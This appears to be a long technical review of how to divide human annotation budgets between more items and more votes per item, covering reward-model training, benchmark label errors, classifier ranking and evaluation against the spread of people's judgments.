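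On held-out MultiPref pairs, the four-vote models beat the best version of the single-vote model by less than a percentage point. That version was trained for only two passes over the data and scored 74.2%. Repeated votes may be enough for a narrow task where new pairs closely resemble the training pairs, but a reward model for general use needs the coverage that comes from labeling more pairs.

The extra votes also helped only with the right training method. When Kaufmann and colleagues used the four votes as soft labels in ordinary Bradley–Terry training, scores changed by −0.4 to +0.5 points, and no change was statistically significant.

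They tested policies only on simulated control and driving tasks, and used simulated rewards as the signal of strength. Policies generally improved, but many differences were within the margin of error.

### Contested pairs need more than one score

Annotators disagreed on many MultiPref pairs, and on 11% of all pairs, some strongly preferred one response while others strongly preferred the other. Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models can detect such disagreement. They trained some models based on Llama-3-8B on majority labels and others on each vote separately, then tested them on 500 other pairs.

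Merging the votes into majority labels made the models more confident. On MultiPref pairs where annotators agreed, the Bradley–Terry model gave its preferred response an average probability of 0.79 after training on majority labels and 0.67 after training on separate votes. On pairs that most annotators called a tie, the averages were 0.66 and 0.58. The two models predicted individual annotators' choices about equally well, with an accuracy of 66.3% for majority labels and 64.8% for separate votes.

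These models predicted a larger score gap between responses in contested pairs than in ties. A model trained on merged HelpSteer2 ratings predicted an average gap of 1.57 points on pairs where annotators agreed, 1.22 on contested pairs and 0.86 on ties. The gap was 1.34 where annotators strongly preferred opposite responses. A policy trained on such scores would learn to favor one side of a real disagreement, with a training signal only somewhat weaker than in a clear case.

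Keeping the votes separate didn't solve this. Zhang and colleagues measured how often a model's reward gap was smaller for a pair of responses that annotators disagreed on than for a pair they agreed on. Guessing would score 50%, and Bradley–Terry models scored 44% to 49%, whichever labels they were trained on. With a single score per response, a model can represent a small gap between two responses, but not that half of the annotators love a response and the other half dislike it.

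They then trained a model to predict each response's average reward and how much people's rewards vary around it. It detected contested pairs 61.5% of the time on MultiPref and 58.2% on HelpSteer2, and predicted preferences as accurately as the standard models. Detection is still weak, but it gives developers some use for the extra votes. Developers could treat contested prompts differently during training, for example by having the model ask what the user wants.

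### What filtering by agreement does

Dropping the pairs on which annotators disagree removes nearly all careless errors. If annotators carelessly mislabel a clear pair 5% of the time, three votes will be unanimous 86% of the time, and about one in 7,000 of those unanimous labels will be wrong.

Filtering also exaggerates the reward gaps. Suppose a builder collects k votes on each pair and keeps only the unanimous ones. If annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a surviving pair has the label "A is better" is

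$$\frac{p^k}{p^k+(1-p)^k} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the reward gap multiplied by k. For example, if people split 60–40 on each pair and we keep only the pairs on which all three votes agree, the labels on those pairs split 77–23, so the reward model learns a gap three times too large.

In this ideal case the order of the responses is still correct, which is all a developer needs to pick the best one. The stretched gaps matter more in reinforcement learning, where developers usually penalize the policy for moving away from its starting point. According to the standard formula that Han and colleagues use, tripling every reward has the same effect as cutting that penalty to a third. A developer who knows the factor can correct for it by tripling the penalty. But if some pairs had three votes and others had five, the filter stretches the gaps unevenly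 and no single correction will work.

The filter also discards most of the judgments on moderately clear pairs. If 70% of people prefer one response, collecting three judgments on each of 4,000 pairs leaves about 1,480 unanimous pairs. By the information formula, these contain about 36% as much information about the reward gap as one judgment on each of 12,000 pairs. This calculation assumes that all disagreement follows the Bradley–Terry model, so filtering looks better if careless votes are common.

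Filtering out near-ties discards particularly useful pairs. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) found that labeling pairs with small predicted reward gaps worked better on a limited budget. Its judgments came from a simulated annotator, which doesn't get tired or overlook subtle differences, so the advantage may be smaller with people. Filtering the test set as well can make a reward model look better than it is. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* kept only 291 clear preferences from 821 judgments, so its 72.8% accuracy is weak evidence of how well the model handles close calls.

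Still, adding unchecked pairs may barely help. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that 12 million extra uncurated preference pairs brought almost no improvement, while adding curated pairs improved the reward model steadily. With 290,000 curated pairs, an 8-billion-parameter model beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. People verified fewer than 500,000 pairs, at an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 each, and an automatic process curated tens of millions more. Checking a pair again can evidently be worth paying for when the first label came from an unreliable source, but that is a different situation from paying careful annotators for three votes on every pair.

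## How many labels does a test item need when it has one right answer?

Dataset builders often collect more judgments per item for testing than for training. In *Tailoring Vaccine Messaging with Common-Ground Opinions*, Stureborg, Chen and colleagues (2024) built a dataset of replies to worries about vaccines. Each reply was written to appeal to an opinion the reader already holds. Crowdworkers chose the better of two replies, with one judgment per training item, "to maximize diversity", and three per test item.

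Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, give a common reason for the difference: noise averages out over many training examples, but each label in a benchmark counts as the truth. Test sets are also usually smaller, and developers reuse them for every new model, so extra checking seems cheap. But a test score is an average over many items too. The harm from random labeling errors depends on whether the tester wants to know how accurate a classifier is, or only which of several classifiers is most accurate.

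### How wrong labels distort a score

Suppose there are two possible answers, a classifier is right on a share a of the items, and each test label is right with probability q, independently of the classifier's errors. By the same reasoning as for noisy training labels, the classifier's expected score is

$$qa + (1-q)(1-a).$$

The table shows the scores when each judgment has an accuracy of 0.9.

| True accuracy | Score with one judgment per item | Score with three votes | Score with five votes |
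|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.900 | 0.972 | 0.991 |
| 0.95 | 0.860 | 0.925 | 0.942 |
| 0.90 | 0.820 | 0.878 | 0.893 |
| 0.80 | 0.740 | 0.783 | 0.795 |

On a two-class task where single labels are right 90% of the time, a classifier that is also right 90% of the time has an expected score of only 82%, if its errors are independent of the label errors. It loses 9 percentage points on items where it is right and the label is wrong, and gains 1 point on items where both are wrong. Adding items doesn't change the expected score, but using the majority of three votes per item raises it to 88%.

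A tester who knows q can undo the bias by solving the formula for a:

$$a = \frac{\text{score} - (1-q)}{2q-1}.$$

A score of 0.82 then gives (0.82 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.9, the true accuracy. The result is sensitive to q, though. If the tester believes q is 0.95, she will calculate an accuracy of 86%, and if she believes it is 0.85, she will get 96%.

If the tester knew q exactly, the corrected accuracy from 12,000 single labels would have a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points. Usually she has to estimate q from repeated judgments. If she labels 11,400 items once and 600 of them a second time, the standard error rises to about 1 point, because 600 pairs give only a rough estimate of q. With three judgments on each of 4,000 items, it falls to about 0.5 points, because the same judgments also show how often annotators agree. Repeated labeling is therefore useful when she needs an accurate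 score. The correction still fails if the classifier makes the same mistakes as the annotators, because those mistakes raise its score.

### Picking the better of two classifiers

Dorner and Hardt ask how to divide a labeling budget so that the better of two classifiers is most likely to score higher on the test set. With one label per item, the expected gap between classifiers with accuracies of 0.95 and 0.90 shrinks from 5 points to 4, but the better one still has the higher expected score.

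They give each test item a score of +1 if only the better classifier matches the label, −1 if only the worse one does, and 0 if the two give the same answer. The better classifier wins if the scores add up to more than zero. A wrong label on an item where the classifiers agree doesn't affect the comparison.

Let p be the accuracy of the worse classifier and p + ε the accuracy of the better one, and assume that all errors are independent. An item can score +1 in two ways. Either the better classifier and the label are right and the worse classifier is wrong, or the better classifier and the label are wrong and the worse classifier is right. Adding the two probabilities, and doing the same for −1, gives

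$$P(+1) = q\varepsilon + p(1-p-\varepsilon), \qquad P(-1) = (1-q)\varepsilon + p(1-p-\varepsilon).$$

The average score per item is the difference, (2q − 1)ε. This is positive whenever annotators do better than chance, so the better classifier will almost certainly win if there are enough items. Voting raises q and therefore the average score, but the same budget then covers fewer items.

Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far a sum of random scores strays from its expected value, suggests that single labels are better. It caps the probability that the better classifier fails to win on n items at

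$$e^{-n(2q-1)^2\varepsilon^2/2}.$$

For a fixed budget, this cap is always lower with single labels, by the same calculation that favored them for training. But the true probability of failure may be far below the cap, and if the gap is much larger for voting than for single labels, voting could still be better.

Dorner and Hardt therefore use Cramér's theorem, which gives the exact rate at which the probability of failure shrinks as the number of items grows. If an item scores +1 with probability x, −1 with probability y and 0 with probability z, each extra item eventually multiplies the probability of failure by about

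$$2\sqrt{xy} + z.$$

Suppose the classifiers are 80% and 85% accurate and q is 0.8. With single labels, x is 0.16, y is 0.13 and z is 0.71, so the factor is 0.9984. Using three judgments to label three items once each multiplies the probability of failure by 0.9953, while using all three on one item multiplies it by 0.9973, so single labeling reduces it faster. Dorner and Hardt prove that this holds for votes of any size. At q = 0.5 neither plan helps identify the better classifier, and the advantage of single labeling grows as q rises.

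The table shows what 1,500 judgments would yield in this example. The last two columns are the lowest probabilities of success that each method can guarantee.

| Judgments per item | Items | Chance that the better classifier wins | Hoeffding guarantee | Cramér guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,500 | 98.4% | 49% | 90% |
| 2, and a third if they differ | about 647 | 96.7% | 40% | 83% |
| 3 | 500 | 94.6% | 32% | 74% |
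| 5 | 300 | 91.5% | 25% | 64% |

Collecting three votes per item instead of one more than triples the risk of failure, from 1.6% to 5.4%.

The tighter guarantee matters more when a benchmark compares many models. In one of Dorner and Hardt's examples, the best classifier is 85% accurate, the others are 75% accurate, and the budget is 1,500 single labels with q = 0.75. Cramér's theorem guarantees with 95% confidence that the best classifier will rank above more than 15 others, while Hoeffding's inequality can't guarantee this for even one.

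The theorem applies only to sufficiently large budgets, with no stated minimum. To check smaller ones, Dorner and Hardt calculated the probabilities for nearly five billion combinations of classifier accuracy, label accuracy, judgments per vote (3 to 11) and number of test items (1 to 1,001). Under the theorem's assumptions, single labeling was never worse than repeated labeling, apart from differences of about one part in a trillion that are probably rounding errors. They conjecture that the result holds for every budget.

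Small gaps between classifiers still require many items. If the classifiers are 80% and 81% accurate, a test with 12,000 single labels will show the better one ahead about 88% of the time, compared with 81% for a test with three votes on each of 4,000 items. Classifiers that make similar mistakes are easier to compare because they disagree on fewer items, which reduces the random variation in the measured gap. If the better classifier is right wherever the worse one is, the test with 12,000 single labels will almost always show it ahead.

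### When single labels can favor the wrong classifier

Dorner and Hardt make exceptions for testers who need a precise accuracy figure and for items that cost money. When items cost money, the break-even prices for training are also a good guide for ranking, because the value of a label depends on (2q − 1)² in both training and ranking.

Label errors that favor the worse classifier are a more serious problem. Suppose only the better classifier is right on 10% of items and only the worse one is right on 5%. If labels are 70% accurate on the first group and 95% accurate on the second, the better classifier's expected lead in percentage points is

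$$(0.4 \times 10) - (0.9 \times 5) = -0.5.$$

With one label per item, the worse classifier scores higher, and labeling more items this way would only make the wrong result more certain. A majority vote of three labels per item raises label accuracy to 78.4% and 99.3%, which puts the better classifier ahead by about 0.75 points.

Dorner and Hardt consider such cases unusual. Items that the better classifier gets wrong tend to be hard, so annotators should make more mistakes on them, which has the opposite effect. The problem could arise if the worse classifier had trained on part of the test set and learned the errors in its labels. Even when label errors favored the worse classifier, single labeling did better in two thirds of the settings they checked. Voting can also do better if it improves labels much more on items where the better classifier is right than on items where the worse one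 is right.

Land and Bikel found a model that may have benefited from label errors. They tested 114 models on seven benchmarks and looked at items whose labels appeared to be wrong. On the preference benchmarks, one version of the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 agreed with 78% of these labels, compared with 38% for other reward models. They can't tell whether test items had leaked into its training data or whether its developers had tuned it too closely to the benchmark. Either way, it would gain points on wrong labels that a better model would lose.

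Dorner and Hardt define the correct label as the one that most annotators would give, so by definition most annotators cannot share a misconception. If the tester instead wants the answer an expert would give, both single labels and majority votes can favor a classifier that shares the annotators' misconceptions. Dorner and Hardt recommend collecting several judgments per item on a small sample, using the disagreements to improve the instructions and the choice of annotators, and then labeling each item in the full test set once.

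The proof covers only items with two possible answers. With more answers, voting could compare better with single labels because wrong votes can be split among several answers. By a rough signal-to-noise calculation, though, labeling three items once each still provides about twice as much information about which classifier is better as labeling one item by a vote of three. This calculation assumes ten possible answers and annotators who are right half the time, with their errors spread evenly over the other nine. Nobody has proved that single labels are better in general, or that they are better than plans that buy a third judgment only when the first two differ.

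### Errors in published benchmarks

Random errors also do little damage to rankings in practice. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), a test of how safely language models behave in different countries, randomly flipped labels at realistic or higher error rates in 1,000 simulations. The average rank correlation with the original order was between 0.933 and 0.975. The researchers caution that this doesn't rule out harm from systematic errors.

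Published benchmarks contain many errors of both kinds. *BigO(Bench)* (2025) cites a 2021 estimate that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across ten widely used test sets, with 6% wrong in the ImageNet validation set. It also explains that such errors can change rankings, because models with greater capacity may learn to reproduce systematic errors that are also in the training data.

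A test of word meanings shows how large the effect can be. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) scored the same predictions against three successive versions of the labels. One of the systems they scored, SANDWiCH, was trained for this task, and the others are general-purpose language models.

| System | Original labels | Labels corrected in 2022 | Labels corrected in 2026 |
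|---|---|---|---|
| SANDWiCH | 86.6% | 86.1% | 85.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.6% | 91.9% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4% | 91.8% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.2% | 92.1% | 94.9% |

A different system ranks first on each version of the labels. SANDWiCH scored slightly higher than some language models on the original labels, but about ten points lower than the same models on the latest labels. Its score fell as the labels improved, so it may have learned some of the annotators' errors from its training data.

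The latest correction changed 211 labels, about 4% of the test set, while the best language model scores only about 33 items higher than the third-best. The differences among the top three models are not statistically significant after allowing for multiple comparisons, so even the corrected labels don't establish which is best.

Philippov and colleagues made this correction with 1,089 judgments, whereas judging all 4,917 items three times would have taken 14,751. They ran eight variants of GPT-5.5 and picked out the 363 items on which at least six variants disagreed with the existing label. Three lexicographers then judged each of these items independently. The researchers changed a label only if at least two lexicographers agreed on the new one. They removed 56 items because at least two lexicographers couldn't answer or all three chose different meanings.

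This method could favor GPT-5.5, because a label could change only if GPT-5.5 disputed it. But the last correction raised Claude Fable 5's score by 3.3 points, nearly as much as GPT-5.5's 3.8, even though Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 after the items were selected. The bias therefore probably explains little of the language models' lead over SANDWiCH, but it could affect the much smaller gaps between the language models.

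Label errors also matter more as models approach a perfect score. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, reviewed parts of 15 older benchmarks. In four of them, including the school mathematics test GSM8K, the share of faulty questions was larger than the share that leading models reportedly got wrong. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, report that revising GSM8K moved the language model DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest to second place.

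Corrections can also change scores a lot without changing rankings much. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* corrected 135 very difficult mathematics problems and removed another 12, together 42% of the set. The news feed Backlist reported in *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* that scores rose but rankings stayed broadly similar.

More votes would not have fixed most of the faults that Vendrow and colleagues found. In the 14 benchmarks for which they count wrong answers and bad questions separately, only 26 of the 336 faulty questions simply had the wrong answer. The other 310 were ambiguous, contradictory or otherwise badly constructed, and the researchers removed them. One GSM8K problem refers to ten cattle stalls and later to twenty. Letting annotators report that such a question has no answer would be more useful than having them vote on one.

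Badly written questions can also affect rankings. *BenchMarker* (2026) compared ten language models on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. Removing questions with writing errors moved models by up to two places, more than removing the same number of questions at random.

Other errors come from automatic labeling rules or from older datasets. Land and Bikel found that mistakes in GSM8K reappeared in later benchmarks that reused its questions. RM-Bench, a test for reward models, has a rule that counts a brief response as better than a detailed one containing a deliberate mistake. Land and Bikel criticize this rule because the brevity sometimes does more harm than the mistake.

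Land and Bikel find suspicious labels by estimating each model's overall ability and checking whether stronger models are more or less likely to agree with a given label. If agreement falls as ability rises, the label is probably wrong. Strong AI models reviewed the 200 labels this method ranked as most suspicious and judged 95% of them wrong. The reviewers may share some mistakes with the tested models, so people should still check the labels before changing them. The method also needs results from many models, so it is better suited to repairing an existing benchmark than to building a new one.

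Even with perfect labels, a test with too few items can't separate closely matched models. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) analyzed SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, and couldn't statistically separate the top 13 of 173 models. On a LiveBench test of instruction following with only 50 tasks, 19 of 81 models were in the leading group. Rechecking the same 50 tasks could remove mistakes, but only adding tasks would reduce the sampling error.

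## How many raters does a test item need when disagreement is part of the answer?

A test of whether a model can recognize offensive comments usually merges people's judgments into one label per comment, which hides how divided people were. A developer may instead want to know how closely the model's answers match the spread of people's answers, especially on toxicity or safety, where careful people disagree. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) reports that AI judges scored against merged labels often seem to match or surpass people when human raters disagree.

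### Four scores for one comment

Suppose 60% of people would call a comment toxic. Model A calls it toxic 95% of the time and model B 45% of the time.

| Metric | What it measures | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Whether the model's most common answer is also people's most common (plurality) answer | Right | Wrong |
| Total variation | Half the sum of the differences between the model's shares and people's | 0.35 | 0.15 |
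| Item-level wins | Which model is closer to people on this item | Loses | Wins |
| KL divergence | How poorly the model's probabilities predict people's answers | 0.56 | 0.05 |

Model A is better on accuracy and worse on every other metric. KL divergence penalizes A heavily because A assigns only a 5% probability to an answer that 40% of people would choose. Over a whole test set, the wins metric counts the items on which each model is closer, regardless of the margin.

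These scores assume that the tester knows the true shares. In practice, she sees only K human answers per item, and often only K sampled answers from the model. Small samples can reverse the result. The table compares a model that matches people's 60–40 split exactly with one that always answers "toxic".

| Answers per item from people and from the model (K) | Average total variation, exact match | Average total variation, always "toxic" |
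|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.06 | 0.40 |

When the model and a person each give one answer per item, total variation is 0 if they agree and 1 if they don't. A model that always gives the most popular answer therefore scores better than one that matches the split in people's answers exactly. Adding more items with one answer each would only make this wrong ranking more certain. On a comment that splits people 90–10, the model that matches the split doesn't get the better average score until there are 11 answers per item.

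### Simulated tests with up to 500 raters per item

Hardly any real dataset has enough judgments to compare many ways of splitting a budget. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita and colleagues therefore simulated the tests:

1. Fit a probability model to the answers in a real dataset, so that simulated people disagree about as much as the real ones did.
2. Draw N items and K human answers to each.
3. Draw K answers per item for model A from the same distribution as the human answers, and for model B from a worsened version. A parameter, ε, sets how much worse B is.
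4. Score both models against the human answers and record the gap.
5. Mix the two models' answers at random and measure the gap again, many times over. The original gap is significant if chance would produce one as large less than 5% of the time.

They used five sets of answers: toxicity ratings of social media comments, safety ratings of chatbot conversations (DICES), offensiveness ratings from 21 countries (D3code), and two questions about the same job-related tweets. Budgets ran from 100 to 50,000 judgments, with 1 to 500 raters per item.

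The table gives the smallest budget that produced a significant result at ε = 0.3. The number in parentheses is the K with the lowest p-value at that budget.

| Data (possible answers) | Accuracy | Total variation | Wins | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (2) | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (120) | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (200) |
| DICES (3) | 1,000 (1) | 500 (80) | 1,000 (20) | 1,000 (300) |
| D3code (2) | 2,500 (2) | 1,000 (140) | 2,500 (60) | 1,000 (100) |
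| Jobs, question 1 (5) | 250 (1) | 250 (40) | 250 (1) | 250 (1) |
| Jobs, question 3 (12) | 500 (100) | 250 (240) | 500 (80) | 500 (500) |

For every dataset, 1,000 judgments or fewer were enough on at least one metric, nearly always with more than ten raters per item. For total variation, 1,000 judgments were always enough, and the best number of raters per item was always at least 40. For accuracy, one or two raters per item usually worked best. Korn and Welty, two of the researchers, therefore advise testers to buy more items if they want to compare models with the majority answer, and more raters per item if they want to capture the range of opinion.

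Dividing the budgets by K shows that the best plan for total variation had only about eight items on Toxicity, six on DICES and one on the third jobs question. A single tweet judged by 240 people can't serve as a benchmark. It was enough in the simulation, probably because model B's errors followed the same random pattern on every item, so any item was a fair sample of its behavior. A real model might handle insults well but misread sarcasm, and a tester would need many kinds of comment to find that out.

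The best split also depends on whether the tester wants to detect a gap or estimate its size. For total variation, the confidence interval around the gap was narrowest with one to ten raters per item, but a narrow interval isn't always informative. On the third jobs question, one rater per item gave an interval 0.020 wide around a gap of 0.003, so the interval probably included zero. With 240 raters, the measured gap was 0.024.

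A moderate number of raters can be worse than either extreme. In one set of simulations based on the Toxicity data, with 2,500 judgments per test, total variation ranked the better model first 86% of the time with one rater per item, 77% to 78% with five to 25, and 87% with 250. The usual three to five raters may therefore be a poor compromise for this metric. But using one rater worked well here because model B's random errors made it agree with people less often. If the other model were overconfident and always gave the popular answer, the same test could rank the wrong model first.

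When models were compared on accuracy, the share of tests in which the better model scored higher fell steadily from 86% with one rater per item to 23% with 250. The plan with 250 raters covers only ten items, so many of its tests presumably ended in ties.

### Closer models need far more judgments

The figure of 1,000 judgments applies to a fairly large simulated gap. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2026) show in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* how quickly the number of judgments needed rises as the gap shrinks. They fitted a similar simulator to seven datasets and treated answers as ratings on a scale. For each item, model B's average rating was off by a random amount of up to ε in either direction.

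The table gives results for mean absolute error, the average distance between the model's mean rating of an item and people's mean rating. Parentheses again show the best K. These values of ε aren't comparable with those in *Forest vs Tree*, because the two simulators worsen model B in different ways.

| Dataset | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 500 (50) | 2,000 (100) | 10,000 (100) |
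| Measuring Hate Speech | 200 (1) | 4,000 (10) | 20,000 (100) |
| ConvAbuse (abuse of chatbots) | 2,000 (50) | 10,000 (100) | 40,000 (100) |
| HS-Brexit (hate speech in tweets) | 10,000 (100) | 100,000 (100) | Not reached |

Halving the gap multiplied the required budget by at least four. On the hate speech data it also raised the best K from 1 to 10 and then to 100, so a plan that easily separates a good model from a bad one may be wrong for comparing two good ones. Homan and colleagues conclude that five to ten responses per item are not enough for many common metrics. They also say that a test with 1,000 items needs at least 25 raters per item to reach significance on mean absolute error. That is 25,000 judgments, far more than some of their own simulations needed, so the figure is better read as applying to close comparisons than as a general minimum.

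Mean absolute error still ignores part of the disagreement. On a five-point scale, a comment that everyone rates 3 has the same mean as one that half of people rate 1 and half rate 5. Earth mover's distance, another of their metrics, separates these cases by measuring how much of one set of ratings must move, and how far, to turn it into the other. Results on this metric also favored many raters per item.

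They report the opposite for item-level wins, where more items and fewer responses per item gave lower p-values. Their explanation is that small changes in the scores seldom change which model wins an item. If model A's error on an item is 0.10 and model B's is 0.12, a fresh set of raters might change A's error to 0.11, but A would still win. Steadier averages therefore matter less for wins than for metrics that use the size of the error. Their detailed results for the seven datasets only partly fit this pattern. At ε = 0.2, wins usually needed fewer raters per item than mean absolute error did, but at ε = 0.1 the best K for wins was 100 on six of the seven datasets.

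The number of judgments needed also depends on the significance test. Some tests average each item's answers and then use only the variation between items. Homan and colleagues' preferred test resamples the items and then the individual answers within each item, and it detected differences with fewer judgments. A tester can use it only if she has kept the individual answers.

### Raters who judge more than one item

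Both simulators draw every human answer separately, as if each rater judged only one item. Real raters usually judge many items, and a strict rater is strict on most of them. Suppose raters' individual tendencies to say "offensive" have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. If the same five people judge every item, their average tendency will typically be about 7 points away from the population's, and adding items will not reduce that gap. With 123 people, the gap will be about 1.4 points.

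Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured how much this changes the required budget. They resampled real answers instead of fitting a distribution, and did so in three ways:

- **Raters redrawn for each item.** This ignores who gave which answer on other items.
- **One group for all items.** This suits DICES, where the same 123 people judged all 350 conversations.
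- **One group per batch.** This suits Toxicity, where the same few raters judged 20 comments at a time.

Model A's answers were a second draw from the human raters. Model B's were drawn the same way, but a share ε of them was then changed at random. The table shows the smallest budget that gave a significant result when ε was 0.2.

| Data and metric | Raters redrawn for each item | Raters kept together |
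|---|---|---|
| DICES, accuracy | 25,000 | Not reached at 50,000 |
| DICES, mean absolute error | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| DICES, KL divergence | 10,000 | 25,000 |
| Toxicity, accuracy | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Toxicity, mean absolute error | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| Toxicity, KL divergence | 1,000 | 2,500 |

Keeping raters together in batches multiplied the number of judgments required by 2.5 to 5 where both methods reached significance. With ε at 0.3, reaching significance with accuracy on Toxicity took 500 judgments when raters were redrawn and 2,500 when they stayed in batches. Estimates that treat answers as independent are therefore probably too low for a project in which a small team judges everything.

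Pandita, Welty and colleagues recommend that dataset builders seriously consider more raters per item. The DICES results support this less than they appear to, because when the method uses one group for all items, K is the size of the whole group, and K = 1 means that one person judges the entire test set. Ordinary single labeling can divide the items among hundreds of people, which averages out their individual tendencies. The results show that a test needs many raters in total, but not how many should judge each item.

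The number of raters in the original data also affects the apparent best K. In Toxicity each comment has five ratings, so a simulated panel of 100 just repeats those five answers. When the researchers cut DICES to five raters, its results began to look like those for Toxicity. Some of the differences between datasets may therefore come from how many people rated each item rather than from the subject matter.

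### Why single labels can still be best for ranking

Dorner and Hardt prove that single labels are best for ranking two classifiers when the right answer is defined as the one most annotators would give. They call research on disagreement "orthogonal" to theirs and agree that one label isn't enough to understand disagreement in detail. For accuracy, the simulations in *Forest vs Tree* mostly support them, with one or two raters per item working best on every dataset except the one with 12 possible answers.

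That may change when items have more than two possible answers. In simulations where one answer was more common than the rest, the best K for accuracy rose from 1 with two answers to 2 with three, 4 with four, 10 with five and 80 with 12. Dorner and Hardt's proof covers only two answers and assumes that each classifier gives one fixed answer per item. A simulated model in *Forest vs Tree* draws its answers at random, so with K = 1 even a perfect model often gives a less popular answer by chance. A higher K helps reveal the model's most common answer as well as the raters'. A tester could ask a real model 80 times without buying 80 human judgments, so these figures probably overstate how many raters each item needs.

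How the model reports its answers matters even more when the target is a spread. Suppose it states a probability for each answer. The tester can then score it on a single person's answer with the logistic loss, −ln q, where q is the probability the model gave to that answer. Averaged over everyone who might be asked, the loss is

$$-\sum_j h_j \ln q_j = \sum_j h_j \ln\frac{h_j}{q_j} - \sum_j h_j \ln h_j,$$

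where h_j is the share of people who choose answer j. The first term on the right is the KL divergence. The second depends only on people, so it cancels when the tester compares two models. In the example with the toxic comment, the average losses are 1.23 for model A and 0.72 for model B, and the difference of 0.51 equals the difference between their KL divergences.

One judgment per item is therefore enough to compare how well two models match the spread of judgments, if both models report probabilities. It is also the best way to divide the budget when items are free, because the average loss has the same form as the other averages for which repeated judgments help only if items cost money. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator doesn't cover models that give soft labels. One judgment per item is not enough for total variation, which takes the absolute difference between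 shares, because random error in the votes inflates that difference.

Something similar works for a model that gives only sampled answers. The tester asks the model twice about each item, finds how often its two answers match, and subtracts twice the rate at which its answers match a single person's. The model with the lower result has answer shares closer to people's in squared distance. On the 60–40 comment, a model that matches the split exactly scores 0.52 − 1.04 = −0.52, and one that always says "toxic" scores 1 − 1.20 = −0.20, so the better model gets the lower score with one human vote per item.

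Predicting a spread doesn't necessarily require many votes per item in other settings either. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* showed this in its conversation experiments, but warns that the result may not carry over to every annotation project.

With one vote per item, a tester can tell which model is closer to people overall, but not how close it is, because that depends on how much people disagree with one another. If closeness is measured by squared distance, the tester can estimate that disagreement from a second vote on a sample of items. To find out whether a model misjudges a particular comment, the tester needs many votes on that comment.

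### Whose disagreement?

None of these studies has checked its recommended split by collecting new data and comparing real models. Pandita and colleagues say this was beyond their budget because it would have required collecting several datasets with more annotations than a normal test needs. They also didn't try other kinds of model error. The evidence comes from a small, overlapping group of researchers and a few datasets, several of which appear in more than one paper.

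Adding raters also doesn't make the pool more representative. Homan and colleagues note that their method estimates only random sampling error. If a platform's workers are younger than a website's users, 100 workers will give a precise estimate of the wrong group's opinion. Matching the pool on age and gender may help only partly, because such traits explained little of the difference between annotators in the data Maurer and colleagues analyzed.

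A metric based on everyone's answers can also hide the views of the people most affected. Suppose a comment mocks a religious group that makes up 5% of the public, and 80% of its members find the comment offensive, compared with 20% of everyone else. Overall, 23% of people find it offensive. If no raters came from the group, the figure would be 20%, a difference too small for most tests to detect. Random recruitment would take 400 raters per item to include about 20 members of the group, so a tester who needs their views should recruit them directly and report their answers separately.
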